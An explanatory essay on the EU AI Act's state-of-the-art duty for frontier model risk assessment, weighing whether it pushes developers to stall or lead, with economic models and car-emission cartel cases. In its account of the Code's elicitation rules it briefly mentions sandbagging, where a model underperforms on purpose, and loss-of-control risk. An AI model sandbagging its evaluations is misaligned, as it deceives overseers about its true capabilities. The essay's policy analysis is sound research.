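# Do state-of-the-art duties make AI developers advance or hold back frontier risk assessment?

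## The EU duty to assess risk at the state of the art, and whom it binds

Frontier AI risk assessment means finding out what large-scale harm a highly capable AI model could contribute to, how probable and severe that harm would be, and whether the developer can release the model despite the risk. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes this a legal duty for certain *providers*, the Act's term for companies that develop an AI model and place it on the EU market.

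The duty covers only general-purpose models with *systemic risk*. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, can perform a wide range of tasks. A systemic risk is a large-scale risk specific to the most capable of these models, such as help with biological weapons or the loss of human control. The Act presumes that a model carries such risk once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, placed GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in this category.

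### From the Act to the Code

Article 55 sets out the duty, and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the full text with annotations. Point (a) of the first paragraph requires providers to evaluate their models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. Points (b) to (d) require providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

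The few lines of statute leave open which tests to run, how many, and how much effort to make. The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies the detail. Independent experts wrote it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025 (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter (hereafter "the Code") deals with systemic risk.

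Signing the Code is voluntary. A provider that signs becomes a *signatory* and can show that it complies with Article 55 by following the Code. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose. CSET calls this benefit a "presumption of conformity", but Article 55(2) reserves that phrase for harmonised standards, the technical standards that European bodies write at the Commission's request. Providers can rely on a code only until such a standard is published. The Commission also promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than other routes to compliance offer.

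### The steps of an assessment

The Code divides the work into numbered Measures, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full. They are easiest to follow with the example of a model that might help a novice without laboratory training make a dangerous pathogen.

The provider starts by identifying risks (Measure 2.1). It must include the pathogen risk, because the Code specifies four risks that every signatory must take up: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The first covers models that significantly lower the barriers for malicious actors, as in the novice's case, and models that increase the damage an already capable group could do. The provider must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as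 a whole.

Next, the provider builds scenarios (Measure 2.2), which are concrete accounts of how the harm could happen. In one, a beginner working alone might consult the model for months, asking it to plan the work and explain each failure. In another, a small group might already include a trained biologist and need help only with the hardest stage. These scenarios need different tests, so a provider that writes only the second may never find out how much its model helps beginners. Meanwhile, the provider gathers information that does not depend on the model (Measure 3.1), such as what the published literature already reveals and what rival models can do.

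Then it tests the model itself (Measure 3.2). A *model evaluation* can be as simple as a set of exam-style questions on virology. It can also be a human uplift study, in which one group of novices attempts laboratory tasks with the model's help and another with only ordinary internet access. The difference in their results measures how much the model helps. The Code also gives the example of red-teaming, in which experts probe the model for dangerous answers. Some of the testing must be open-ended, since a fixed list of questions will miss an ability nobody thought to ask about.

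A low score means little if the testers did not try hard. Commercial models refuse many questions about pathogens, and a test that counts refusals as ignorance understates the danger from anyone who can get past the refusals. The Code therefore requires *elicitation*, which means bringing out a model's full abilities by fine-tuning it, improving the prompts, giving it tools or letting it compute for longer. At a minimum, testers must match the elicitation skills of the misuse actors in the scenario. They must also reduce the risk of sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose. The Code gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for testing for most risks and methods. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than a model that has already passed, or the provider searched early and found nobody qualified.

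Test scores alone do not measure risk. If the novices with the model complete twice as many laboratory tasks as those without it, whether anyone is more likely to come to harm still depends on how many people would try, whether they could obtain materials, and which stages the tests left out. *Risk modelling* (Measure 3.3) means tracing the pathways from the model to the harm, and *risk estimation* (Measure 3.4) means estimating the probability and severity of that harm. The format rules allow the estimate to be a verbal score such as "moderate" or a matrix of likelihood against impact, as well as a number.

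Finally, the provider decides whether the risk is acceptable (Measures 4.1 and 4.2). It compares its findings with the tiers it has set in its *Framework*, the document on how it assesses, accepts and reduces systemic risk across its models. For the specified risks, the tiers must describe measurable capabilities. For example, a tier might begin where a model can guide a novice through every stage of making a known pathogen. The provider adds a safety margin for errors such as weak elicitation. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it may not proceed. It withholds or restricts the model, adds safeguards, and repeats the assessment.

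CSET points out that providers choose the acceptable level of risk themselves, but finds it reassuring that they must set it before deciding to release a model. This is only a limited safeguard, because a provider can revise its Framework as long as it keeps the document up to standard and explains the change in a log. Providers send the reasoning behind each release in a *Model Report* to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. The public gets a summary at most, and only where publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

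### How good the methods must be

The Code does not hold every step to the same level. Two terms carry most of the weight:

| Step | Measure | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Identify risks | 2.1 | A structured process; no level named |
| Build scenarios | 2.2 | Appropriate |
| Gather background information | 3.1 | Appropriate breadth and depth |
| Evaluate the model | 3.2 | At least state-of-the-art |
| Model the risk | 3.3 | At least state-of-the-art |
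| Estimate the risk | 3.4 | At least state-of-the-art |
| Decide on acceptance | 4.1 | Appropriate tiers and safety margin |

In the glossary of the Future of Life Institute copy, *best practice* means the methods "accepted amongst providers" of systemic-risk models as the best for assessing and mitigating systemic risks at a given time. *State of the art* means "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". *Appropriate* means "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessment or mitigation, and a provider may meet this standard through best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative than either.

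So a signatory cannot meet its duties on evaluation, modelling and estimation merely by doing what its competitors do. The forefront does not depend on what providers accept as best practice, and it may lie outside the industry, in a university or a government testing institute. The gap between best practice and the forefront was probably large in July 2025. CSET judged the Code's measures significantly more rigorous than the best practices at the time, and cited a review in which fewer than half of the firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to risks such as bioterrorism.

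The word "appropriate" gives developers less discretion than it seems to. According to the Code's first recital, appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. For example, a model that fails elementary biology questions under strong elicitation presumably does not need a months-long uplift study.

The Code also goes further than the Act by extending the state-of-the-art standard to risk modelling, risk estimation and the Framework as a whole. Article 55 of the Act applies the standard only to model evaluation, not to the general duty to assess systemic risks.

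The Code does not list the methods that currently qualify as state of the art. Its examples of evaluation methods range from question sets to uplift studies, and it does not rank them. Instead, each signatory must be able to justify its choice of method to the AI Office on request (Measure 10.1). What the duty requires therefore changes as the field develops, and an advance by one provider may change what the AI Office later expects of the others.

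### Who has signed

The European Commission's page listed twenty-one companies as full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The list does not reliably show how many companies the safety duties bind, because a provider may sign the safety chapter even if it has no systemic-risk model and no plans for one (European Commission, *General FAQ*, 2025). The experts who chaired the drafting of that chapter wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under it. They also warned that the 10^25 threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years unless the Commission adjusted it.

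Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, a decision it announced on 31 July 2025, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). It is therefore in the same position as Google or OpenAI on risk assessment, but has to show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

*Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that Meta's global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, announced on 18 July 2025 that the company would not sign the code, saying it created legal uncertainty and included measures beyond the Act's scope. Meta later signed a different EU code, on labelling AI-generated content, as Bug's *I Meta prihvaća nova europska pravila za označavanje AI generiranih slika* reports. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese developers, are also missing from the Commission's list of signatories.

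A provider that refuses the Code is still bound by the Act. Under Article 55(2), a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Meta must therefore still run evaluations that reflect the state of the art whenever it places a systemic-risk model on the EU market. It has more room to argue about risk modelling and estimation, where the explicit standard comes from the Code, but it must make that argument to the Commission, which has already endorsed the Code as adequate. Kroet also reported that companies outside the Code could expect more inspections.

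### Dates and penalties

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, three weeks after the Code appeared. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began to apply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. In the meantime, the AI Office received information from providers and held technical compliance dialogues, which the Commission intends to keep as its first tool, according to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (European Commission, 2026). For that year, providers had a binding duty but faced no EU fine for neglecting it, and most of their conduct since the Code appeared falls in that period.

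The AI Office can now demand information, request access to a model for its own evaluations, require a provider to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted or recalled. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

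The first formal requests for information went out within weeks, on 24 August 2026 according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). Mätzler adds that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions on Article 55, and Mondaq lists independent external evaluations among the subjects of the requests. According to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, has since confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms were among the recipients.

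Judging whether a risk assessment meets the state of the art takes expertise. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that a panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office. In July 2025, the Code's chairs worried that nobody in the Office had the job of following the frontier. Without such staff, the Office would have to learn much of what is possible from the companies it supervises.

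A duty of this kind may make providers stall on improving their risk assessment methods, because better methods could raise the standard they must later meet. It may instead make them lead, because a company whose methods become the reference shapes what the AI Office expects of everyone. Or the duty may make little difference, because other forces, such as the growing abilities of the models or pressure from outside the EU, decide how fast the methods improve.

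## The case that the duty gives providers reason to hold methods back

Suppose a provider has always tested its models' knowledge of pathogens with exam-style questions, and its researchers now devise a laboratory study that catches dangers the questions miss. The study costs €3 million per model. If the provider runs it on its new flagship model and reports the result, the AI Office learns that such a study is feasible and what it can reveal. When the next model arrives, officials can ask why the provider did not repeat the study, and they can ask every other provider why it has not run one. The first provider would have a weak case for saying the study is too expensive, because it paid for one last time. It then has to pay for the study on every later model, including minor ones where it would have thought the money wasted. A provider that foresees this may decide never to run the first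 study.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the study costs €3 million. It is worth €4 million to the provider on the flagship, because the provider needs to know how strong the safeguards must be, but only €1 million on each of the ten smaller models that follow. If the choice were its own, the provider would run the study once and gain €1 million. But if it sees an even chance that the AI Office will then require the study every time, it must also count the €2 million it would lose on each repetition. The expected loss is half of €20 million, or €10 million, so the provider does better to keep its exam questions, even though it considered the better test worth the price on the flagship.

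Economists call this a ratchet effect, because the standard moves up but not back down. The term comes from the study of Soviet industry, where managers took care not to beat their production targets by much because they could expect higher ones the next year. Few companies would believe a regulator that tried to remove the problem by promising to ignore what it learns from good performers, since an official who knows of a better test will want providers to use it. A state-of-the-art duty rules out such a promise, because the duty's purpose is to keep up with the field.

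How far one provider's advance binds the others depends on the Code's wording and on the AI Office. But providers have a motive to stall if they expect an advance to bind the others, whether or not it does.

### Not looking, not adopting, not telling

A provider can simply stop looking for better methods. It then has no pilot study, draft paper or rejection memo to hide. The signs are in its spending and staffing. Its testing team stays small while its models and revenue grow, or its researchers leave for institutes where they can do the work. Outsiders invent methods that one would have expected from the company, which has far better access to its own models. These signs are hard to tell from ordinary neglect, because a company that puts every good engineer on the next model will look much the same.

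A provider may also find a better method and decline to adopt it. Outsiders can sometimes see this, for example when a company's researchers publish a stronger elicitation technique but its system card (the document on tests and safeguards that a developer publishes at release) still reports results from the old one a year later. Declining to adopt a method gives little legal protection once the method is public, since it may count as state of the art even if no company uses it. The tactic works mainly while the method is private or experts disagree about whether it is any good.

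A provider can also use the better method internally but rely on the familiar one in its formal assessment. Outsiders can sometimes infer this from a decision that the published evidence does not explain, such as a sudden delay for a model with unremarkable scores. More often the evidence is in internal documents and comes out only through a leak, a former employee or a formal request from the AI Office. Keeping a relevant result from the AI Office is the riskiest way to stall, because the provider is then misleading its supervisor. But public silence on its own is weak evidence of stalling, since companies have commercial reasons to guard good methods and a detailed protocol for testing pathogen skills might help an attacker.

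### When the result costs more than the test

A provider may worry more about the result of a risk assessment than about its cost. Elicitation is the clearest example. If testers count the best performance they can obtain, more elicitation can raise the score but cannot lower it. A higher score can move the model into a higher risk tier, which may mean costly safeguards or a delayed release.

Suppose a model tested with ordinary prompting falls in a tier that needs no special safeguards, but the testers see a one-in-five chance that a month of fine-tuning would reveal much greater capabilities. If a higher score would delay the release by three months and cost the provider €200 million, the month of testing has an expected cost of €40 million, not counting the testers' pay.

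Testing a model can leave a provider worse off, because it cannot ignore what it finds. It has committed itself to tiers in its Framework, the AI Office can ask for the result, and after an accident the company's own files would show that it had known of the risk. As long as it has not run the test, it can still release the model in good conscience, or at least without a record that it knew of the risk. Decision theorists usually hold that free information cannot leave decision-makers worse off, because they can ignore it, but this applies to someone who decides alone and answers to nobody.

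This value of not knowing does not depend on the ratchet, since it would exist even under a fixed list of required tests. It concerns the model that the provider is about to release, whereas the ratchet concerns later models. It is also much greater for some methods than for others. Stronger elicitation can bring only bad news or no news, while better risk estimation can also bring good news, for example if a study of how attackers obtain materials shows that a worrying score hardly matters. A provider that expects good news from a better method has a reason to pay for it.

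Not knowing what a model can do also carries risks for the provider. Under the Code's safety margin, a provider that tests badly should have to stop at a lower score. Once the model is on sale, outsiders can try to elicit its abilities and publish what the provider missed. Negligence is enough for a fine, and a provider that chose not to look will have trouble presenting its ignorance as bad luck. It may also end up responsible for a disaster it did not foresee. Whether these risks outweigh the advantage depends a good deal on how likely the provider thinks it is that anyone will find out. The legal risk was small until fines became possible in August 2026.

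### The argument in economics and law

Economists studied the stalling argument before AI regulation existed, including in work on American car exhaust rules. Yao (1988), in *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control*, applied game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others will do, to the car industry. Game theory suits this setting because a manufacturer knows better than the regulator how clean its cars could be, and can anticipate how the regulator will respond to its research results when it decides how much research to do.

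Kleit (1988), in *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations*, a US Federal Trade Commission working paper on which Yao gave advice, examines rules that require firms to invest heavily before the rules take effect. If a firm has not invested enough by then, enforcing the rule can do society serious harm. For example, a regulator might have to stop the sale of cars that people need. Economists call a policy "time inconsistent" when it is sensible to announce but unattractive to carry out. A firm that expects the regulator to be reluctant to enforce a rule has less reason to invest.

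In the ratchet, the firm holds back so that the regulator will not learn what is possible, whereas in Kleit's case the regulator may know what it wants but find that insisting on it has become too disruptive. Both could arise in AI. Kleit's form of resistance works best when the whole industry is behind. If no provider had a sound way to test for loss of control, the AI Office could hardly take every leading model off the European market until somebody invented one. If a single provider had a sound test, the Office could restrict the others' models with much less disruption, because customers could still use that provider's models.

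Car makers' public statements fit either account. According to a report for the California Air Resources Board, the industry typically opposes emission rules as too costly or technically infeasible, yet in most cases the final rules took effect gradually or had a modest effect on vehicle costs. The companies had not necessarily exaggerated. Regulators may have kept costs down by heeding their objections and introducing rules gradually, and the report also identifies two periods, 1975 and 1979–1981, when sharply tighter standards did require costly new technology.

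German law offers a closer parallel, because it uses the same phrase as the AI Act. The *Federal Immission Control Act*, which covers air pollution and noise from industrial installations, defines the state of the art as the state of development of advanced processes. An authority that applies this definition has to find out which processes work, and the people who run the plants know this best. That is why Germans joke about a *Schweigekartell der Oberingenieure*, a cartel of silence among chief engineers. Each knows that the plant could run cleaner, but none says so, because the authority would then require it of them all.

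The joke describes a motive but is not evidence of its effect. If chief engineers everywhere kept silent, technical rules should produce clearly less innovation than charges on emissions, but empirical studies have found no clear ranking between the two. One likely reason is that a supplier of filters profits when the authorities require them, so it will tell the authorities what filters can do. In AI, independent evaluation companies are in a similar position, and government testing institutes have no models of their own to protect.

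*Torts and Innovation* (Parchomovsky and Stein, 2008) reaches a related conclusion about accident law, where courts decide whether a defendant was negligent, a product defective or a doctor at fault partly by looking at custom, meaning what others in the trade usually do. Parchomovsky and Stein argue that this reliance on custom "taxes innovators and subsidizes replicators". If one surgeon uses the standard technique, another tries a promising new one, and both patients come to harm, the first can point to common practice, while the second has to defend the choice on its merits. It is therefore safer for a surgeon to use the standard technique.

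The state-of-the-art standard partly remedies the problem that Parchomovsky and Stein describe. Custom resembles the Code's best practice, which is not enough for evaluations, so a provider that copies others loses the protection that custom gives in court. Part of the problem may survive in daily practice, though. A provider that runs a benchmark familiar to the AI Office has little to explain, whereas one that replaces it with a new method must persuade officials that the new method is at least as good. If they are slow to agree, the innovating provider has to fund the argument as well as the research.

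### Two cases from the car industry

In 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. According to *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (C.D. Cal. 1970), the suit charged them with conspiring to eliminate competition in developing, making and installing air pollution control equipment, and in buying patents on it. Time's *Autos cooperation or conspiracy* reported that the suit accused them of "hindering and delaying" such devices as far back as 1953. The federal government had encouraged the companies to work together on exhaust controls, which gave them a legitimate reason to meet.

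No court decided whether the charge was true. Before the suit, a grand jury had investigated for eighteen months without returning an indictment. The two sides then negotiated for eight months and settled. The companies refused any settlement that included an admission of liability, and they paid no fine. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982), the decree of October 1969 barred them from sharing confidential information on emission controls and from conspiring to show regulators a united front on safety and emission standards.

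States, cities and counties tried to join the case, most of them to claim damages, but the judge refused. He did order the Justice Department to preserve the grand jury's evidence so that claimants could obtain it for good cause. A group of states also filed a complaint in the U.S. Supreme Court, alleging harm to their economies and their citizens' health. In 1981 the Justice Department agreed to let the decree lapse, but the court withdrew its approval because the parties had not followed the required procedure. The court then issued a *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), still without a trial or a finding of fact.

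Modern diesel cars inject a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, into their exhaust to remove harmful nitrogen oxides. The more AdBlue a car uses, the sooner its driver must refill, unless the manufacturer fits a bigger tank. In *Case AT.40178* (2021), the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, including Audi and Porsche, coordinated the size of their AdBlue tanks and the distance a car could travel between refills. Between June 2009 and October 2014, when this took place, they also exchanged information on the AdBlue consumption they assumed.

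EUbusiness reports that the companies used this agreement to remove uncertainty about "over-fulfilment", meaning cutting emissions by more than the law required. Each could do only what the law required without worrying that a rival would advertise a much cleaner car. DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021) quotes Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, as saying that the companies had "possessed the technology to reduce harmful emissions beyond what was legally required".

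The fines came to €875 million. Autocar's *EU fines BMW, VW for colluding with Daimler on emissions tech* gives Volkswagen's share as €502 million and BMW's as €373 million. Daimler would have owed €727 million but paid nothing, because it had revealed the cartel. According to the law firm Kramer Levin's note *Car emissions case*, the Commission reduced the fines by 20% because it had never before punished a cartel over technical development alone. The Commission also investigated particle filters for petrol cars but did not find enough evidence of a violation, according to Reed Smith's *EC imposes 875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers for jeopardising* (2021).

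The decision is limited evidence that the agreement made the air dirtier. Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory* explains that the Commission treated the agreement as an infringement "by object", meaning it was illegal whether or not anyone carried it out. CleanTechnica's *European Commission Fines Car Manufacturers €875 Million For Antitrust Violations*, a reprint of the official announcement, adds that the Commission did not determine whether the cars met or exceeded emission standards. BMW Group's *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers* maintains that the company always built its tanks well above the agreed sizes, often two to a car, and that the Commission recognised this in its decision. BMW has an interest in this account, but if it is right, one of the three members was departing from the agreement throughout.

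### Whether a firm would stall alone

In both cases the authorities alleged or found collusion, but providers weighing up the Code are not known to be colluding. The car makers may also have had other reasons to hold back. The Commission's letter on the AdBlue case describes an agreement not to compete on cleaning, which companies might want simply because bigger tanks cost money and take up space. The letter gives no motive, and nothing in it indicates that the companies feared a higher legal limit later. The American decree fits the ratchet better, since it barred a united front towards regulators, but the companies never admitted the allegations behind it.

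The firms would have had little to discuss if each had gained by holding back whatever the others did, so their need for an agreement is some evidence against lone stalling. *Colluding Against Environmental Regulation* (Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues, 2021) models the German case as one in which a firm raises its profits by polluting more than it should, and finds that firms lower their expected penalties by doing this jointly. A manufacturer with a small tank stands out only if its rivals have larger ones. By the same reasoning, a provider whose biological tests were visibly weaker than everyone else's would invite questions from the AI Office.

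The ratchet is also hard for one firm to stop. Suppose a provider has invented the new laboratory study, and five other organisations each have an independent one in five chance of inventing and publishing it within the year. If the provider stays silent, the study remains secret only if none of the five publishes it, which has a probability of 0.8 to the fifth power, or about one third. Otherwise the study comes out anyway, and the provider has to run it without the credit for having been first. With only one other organisation able to invent it, the study would stay secret four times in five. Stalling alone is therefore most plausible where a method requires something that few others have, such as access to a model's internal workings or to a version without safeguards.

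Still, the known cases probably over-represent agreements between companies. Antitrust law applies to agreements, which leave minutes and emails, and a partner may confess, as Daimler did. A company that quietly decides on its own not to fund a line of research breaks no antitrust rule and gives investigators nothing to seize. Rivals can sometimes hold back together without meeting. The 5 to 15 providers that the Code's chairs had in mind are few enough for each to watch what the others publish and stay close to it.

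If AI providers did make a pact, the AdBlue letter gives some idea of whether the Commission's competition department would pursue them. The department saw no reason to pursue the car makers for setting joint minimum quality requirements for parts, because each remained free to go further, or for preparing a common position on future laws. On that reasoning, a shared minimum for dangerous-capability tests would probably be safe, but an understanding that nobody would test beyond it would not.

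By contrast, a provider needs no partners to benefit from not knowing what its model can do. If it under-elicits its own model, it avoids the higher risk tier this year, whatever methods its competitors invent or publish. It loses that advantage only if someone else tests the model properly or the AI Office demands stronger elicitation. This is the reason to stall that a single provider can most easily act on. The car cases have little bearing on it, because a bigger AdBlue tank could not reveal anything that would have kept the car off the market.

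## The case that the duty rewards providers who lead

A provider that has already run the €3 million laboratory study has a partner laboratory, a working protocol and staff who know what goes wrong. If the AI Office begins to expect such a study from everyone, this provider can repeat it at once, while rivals that have not started must look for a laboratory. The provider may therefore want to publish its study because of the higher requirement, which under the ratchet was a reason to hide it.

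### Supplying the yardstick

The Code doesn't specify which methods count as state of the art, so someone's method has to become the standard. Suppose one provider measures pathogen risk by comparing novices in a real laboratory, while another asks biologists to grade plans written by its model. Each has spent two years building its tools. If the AI Office starts to ask for laboratory comparisons, the first provider can keep using its tools, while the second has to build new ones. The first would gain even if the industry's average testing cost stayed the same, because the others would have to learn its methods.

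The Code's drafters wanted advances to spread. The sixth recital of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* says the Code should encourage providers "to advance the state of the art in AI safety and security". It adds that a provider's innovation merits "consideration for wider adoption" if it achieves equal or better safety more efficiently. The chairs of the drafting group also wrote that the chapter could be a starting point for global standards, which would make it more valuable for a provider to have supplied its methods. Still, the recital offers only consideration, and the more efficient methods it describes would tend to make compliance cheaper for rivals too.

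In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk he gave the month after the Code appeared, Campos (2025) thought there was a substantial chance that the AI Office would ask companies to implement a good new method within 8 to 12 months of noticing it. He was addressing researchers outside the companies, but a provider could also send its work to the AI Office. His estimate is an informed guess, and he has a stake in the answer. He founded SaferAI, which studies and rates companies' risk management and works on risk modelling and risk estimation, areas where he saw a direct route from research to requirement.

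Campos also expected the Code to improve the industry's best practice more than its worst. No company was ahead on every part of risk assessment, so even the leaders had something to improve, while the weakest companies would probably do as little as they could get away with. He said company representatives had told him they gave the Code far higher priority than earlier voluntary promises. If so, providers have reason to influence what the Code comes to require.

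What counted as state of the art was still unsettled in early 2026. Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least*, observed that evaluation methods were advancing faster than the formal standards needed to compare their results. He also described how EU expectations might spread abroad. If one set of evaluations satisfied regulators in several countries, companies would save money by using it everywhere, and the provider that designed it would have the least to change.

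Christoph's own proposal would limit this gain, because other providers would not have to adopt the leader's test. He wants the AI Office to standardise how providers report their evaluations, including who had access to the model and how hard the testers tried, but to let them choose different methods.

### Trust, advice and the safety margin

AI Office officials who want to know whether a new test is feasible will probably ask a provider that has tried it. Christoph mentions a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, whose job is to help signatories apply the Code coherently. In such a group, a provider with two years of results can say what a test costs and what it misses, while one that has never run the test can only object in general terms.

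A company can use this position to obtain rules that suit it. *For Safety or Profit?* (2019), a study of domestic health and safety standards, shows that companies sometimes want stricter standards on their own products and get them by choosing what scientific information to give the regulator. An AI provider might similarly supply excellent evidence on biological risks, where its safeguards are strong, and much less on manipulation, where they are weak. The AI Office might then demand more on biological risks and give less attention to manipulation.

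Better measurement can also help a provider release a model, because it may justify a smaller safety margin under Measure 4.1. A provider that elicits a model's capabilities thoroughly, and whose past assessments have proved accurate, has less uncertainty to allow for, although the Code does not guarantee it a smaller margin.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a provider's danger tier begins at 60 points on a test of pathogen skills. Its testers have made little effort to elicit the model's abilities, so it leaves a margin of 20 points for any they may have missed and sets its limit at 40. The model scores 42 and cannot go on sale without further safeguards. After a month of fine-tuning, it scores 50, but the testers now have good evidence that few abilities remain hidden. They reduce the margin to 5 points, which raises the limit to 55, and the provider can release the model.

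Stronger elicitation can therefore benefit a provider. Here it raised the score by 8 points but reduced the margin by 15. Had it raised the score by 20 points, to 62, the provider would have learned that its model was in the danger tier, and would have been better off commercially without the test. A provider that expects a small increase has a reason to test thoroughly, if the AI Office accepts the smaller margin, but one that suspects a large increase still has a reason to avoid the test.

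### Making rivals pay more

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) describes how a firm can profit by making its competitors' work more expensive. It compares this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a firm cuts its prices to drive others out and hopes to recover its losses later. A firm that raises its rivals' costs need not lose money first. Rivals with higher costs quickly produce less, so the firm can charge more or take some of their customers, even if they stay in the market. The paper gives the example of a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing the leading firm almost nothing.

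The strategy is profitable if the market price rises by more than the leader's average cost does, holding the leader's output constant. Salop and Scheffman (1986) developed this condition in *Cost-Raising Strategies*, using a more general model in which regulation is one way a leading firm might raise costs. The price usually rises by only part of the increase in rivals' costs, because some customers respond by buying less. The size of that part depends on rivals' market share and on how strongly buyers and rivals respond to price.

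For instance, suppose the leader has 40% of the market and its rivals 60%. A price increase of 1% makes customers buy 1% less and rivals offer 2% more. The share of the rivals' extra cost that passes into the price is then

(0.6 × 2) / (0.6 × 2 + 1) ≈ 0.55.

If a new rule raises rivals' costs by €10 per unit, the price rises by about €5.45. The leader gains if the rule raises its own cost per unit by less than that.

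The model does not fit AI risk assessment very well. Its rivals are small firms that take the market price as given, unlike Google or OpenAI. The cost in the example also rises with every unit sold, whereas a provider pays for a laboratory study once per model, however many people use it. A large company would probably pay the €3 million and keep its prices the same, which would give the leader no advantage.

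Delay is a more likely source of advantage. A rival without a laboratory partner may have to postpone a release for months while customers sign contracts with the leader. A smaller rival may decide that a minor model is no longer worth releasing in the EU. However, the Code's eighth recital calls for simplified ways for small and medium-sized enterprises and small mid-caps (the next size up) to comply, where proportionate. The firms least able to afford the study may therefore avoid part of its cost.

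### One model with both motives

Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, combined the ratchet with the motive to raise rivals' costs. In his model, a regulator announces a pollution standard, and firms then decide how much to invest in cheaper ways of meeting it. The regulator revises the standard based on what they have achieved, and finally the firms compete for customers. The regulator, like the AI Office, cannot promise to leave the standard unchanged.

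A firm in this model keeps innovating until the benefit of a little more innovation equals its cost:

own savings + harm to rivals = ratchet + help to rivals + research cost

A firm that innovates saves on its own compliance and gains an advantage if the regulator responds with a stricter standard that raises its rivals' costs. But the stricter standard also raises the firm's own costs, an effect called the ratchet, and the firm loses when rivals copy its technology. The regulator's response encourages innovation if the firm gains more from its rivals' higher costs than it loses from the ratchet, and discourages innovation if the ratchet is larger.

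Puller then calculated an example with one firm and with two identical firms, each time comparing a regulator that commits to its first standard with one that revises it. The standard is the share of pollution per unit of output that firms must remove. The last column gives the proportion of the greatest possible gain in social welfare that the regulation achieves.

| Industry | Regulator | Innovation | Standard | Welfare gain achieved |
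|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | Commits | 0.12 | 0.90 | 98% |
| One firm | Revises | 0.00 | 0.77 | 83% |
| Two firms | Commits | 0.10 | 0.98 | 100% |
| Two firms | Revises | 0.08 | 0.97 | 99% |

The single firm stops innovating once it knows that the regulator will respond to its progress. A firm with a competitor keeps innovating, because if it holds back, the competitor can innovate and bring about a standard that hurts it. But the two firms innovate slightly less than they would under a fixed standard (0.08 against 0.10). In this example, competition removes most of the reason to stall but does not give firms a net reason to lead.

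Puller did find a net reason to lead when one firm could comply much more cheaply than the other. He gave the first firm a cost parameter of 0.25 and varied the second firm's from 0.25 to 0.90. When the second firm's parameter was between 0.55 and 0.75, the first firm innovated more under a regulator that revised the standard than under one that committed to it. Over most of this range, it did so because the higher standard drove the second firm out of the market, which is a drawback for the public. When the cost gap was smaller, the regulator relaxed the standard to preserve competition, and the first firm had almost no reason to innovate more. When the gap was very large, the regulator's best choice was not to regulate.

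The motive to lead also depends on rivals being unable to copy the innovation. In the two-firm example, each firm innovates at a level of 0.08 if none of its technology reaches the other, 0.04 if 40% does, and zero if 80% does.

A provider that hopes to gain an advantage by publishing an evaluation method faces a serious difficulty, because a good publication explains how to repeat the work. The provider keeps an advantage only in what a paper cannot transfer, such as experienced staff, a contract with a suitable laboratory or software built around its own models. It could instead describe the method only in its confidential Model Report, but the AI Office would find it awkward to demand that other companies use a method they cannot read about.

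Puller's main historical case shows how a firm can solve this problem with patents. In the late 1980s the oil company Unocal began researching cleaner-burning gasoline, and it filed for a patent in December 1990. The following June, it showed California's air regulator research indicating that refiners could make such gasoline fairly cheaply. In November 1991 the regulator adopted standards that overlapped with critical parts of Unocal's patent. Unocal had not told the regulator or the other refiners about its pending patents, and it did not announce that it intended to collect royalties until January 1995. Courts later ruled that it could collect 5.75 cents per gallon from refiners that infringed the patent.

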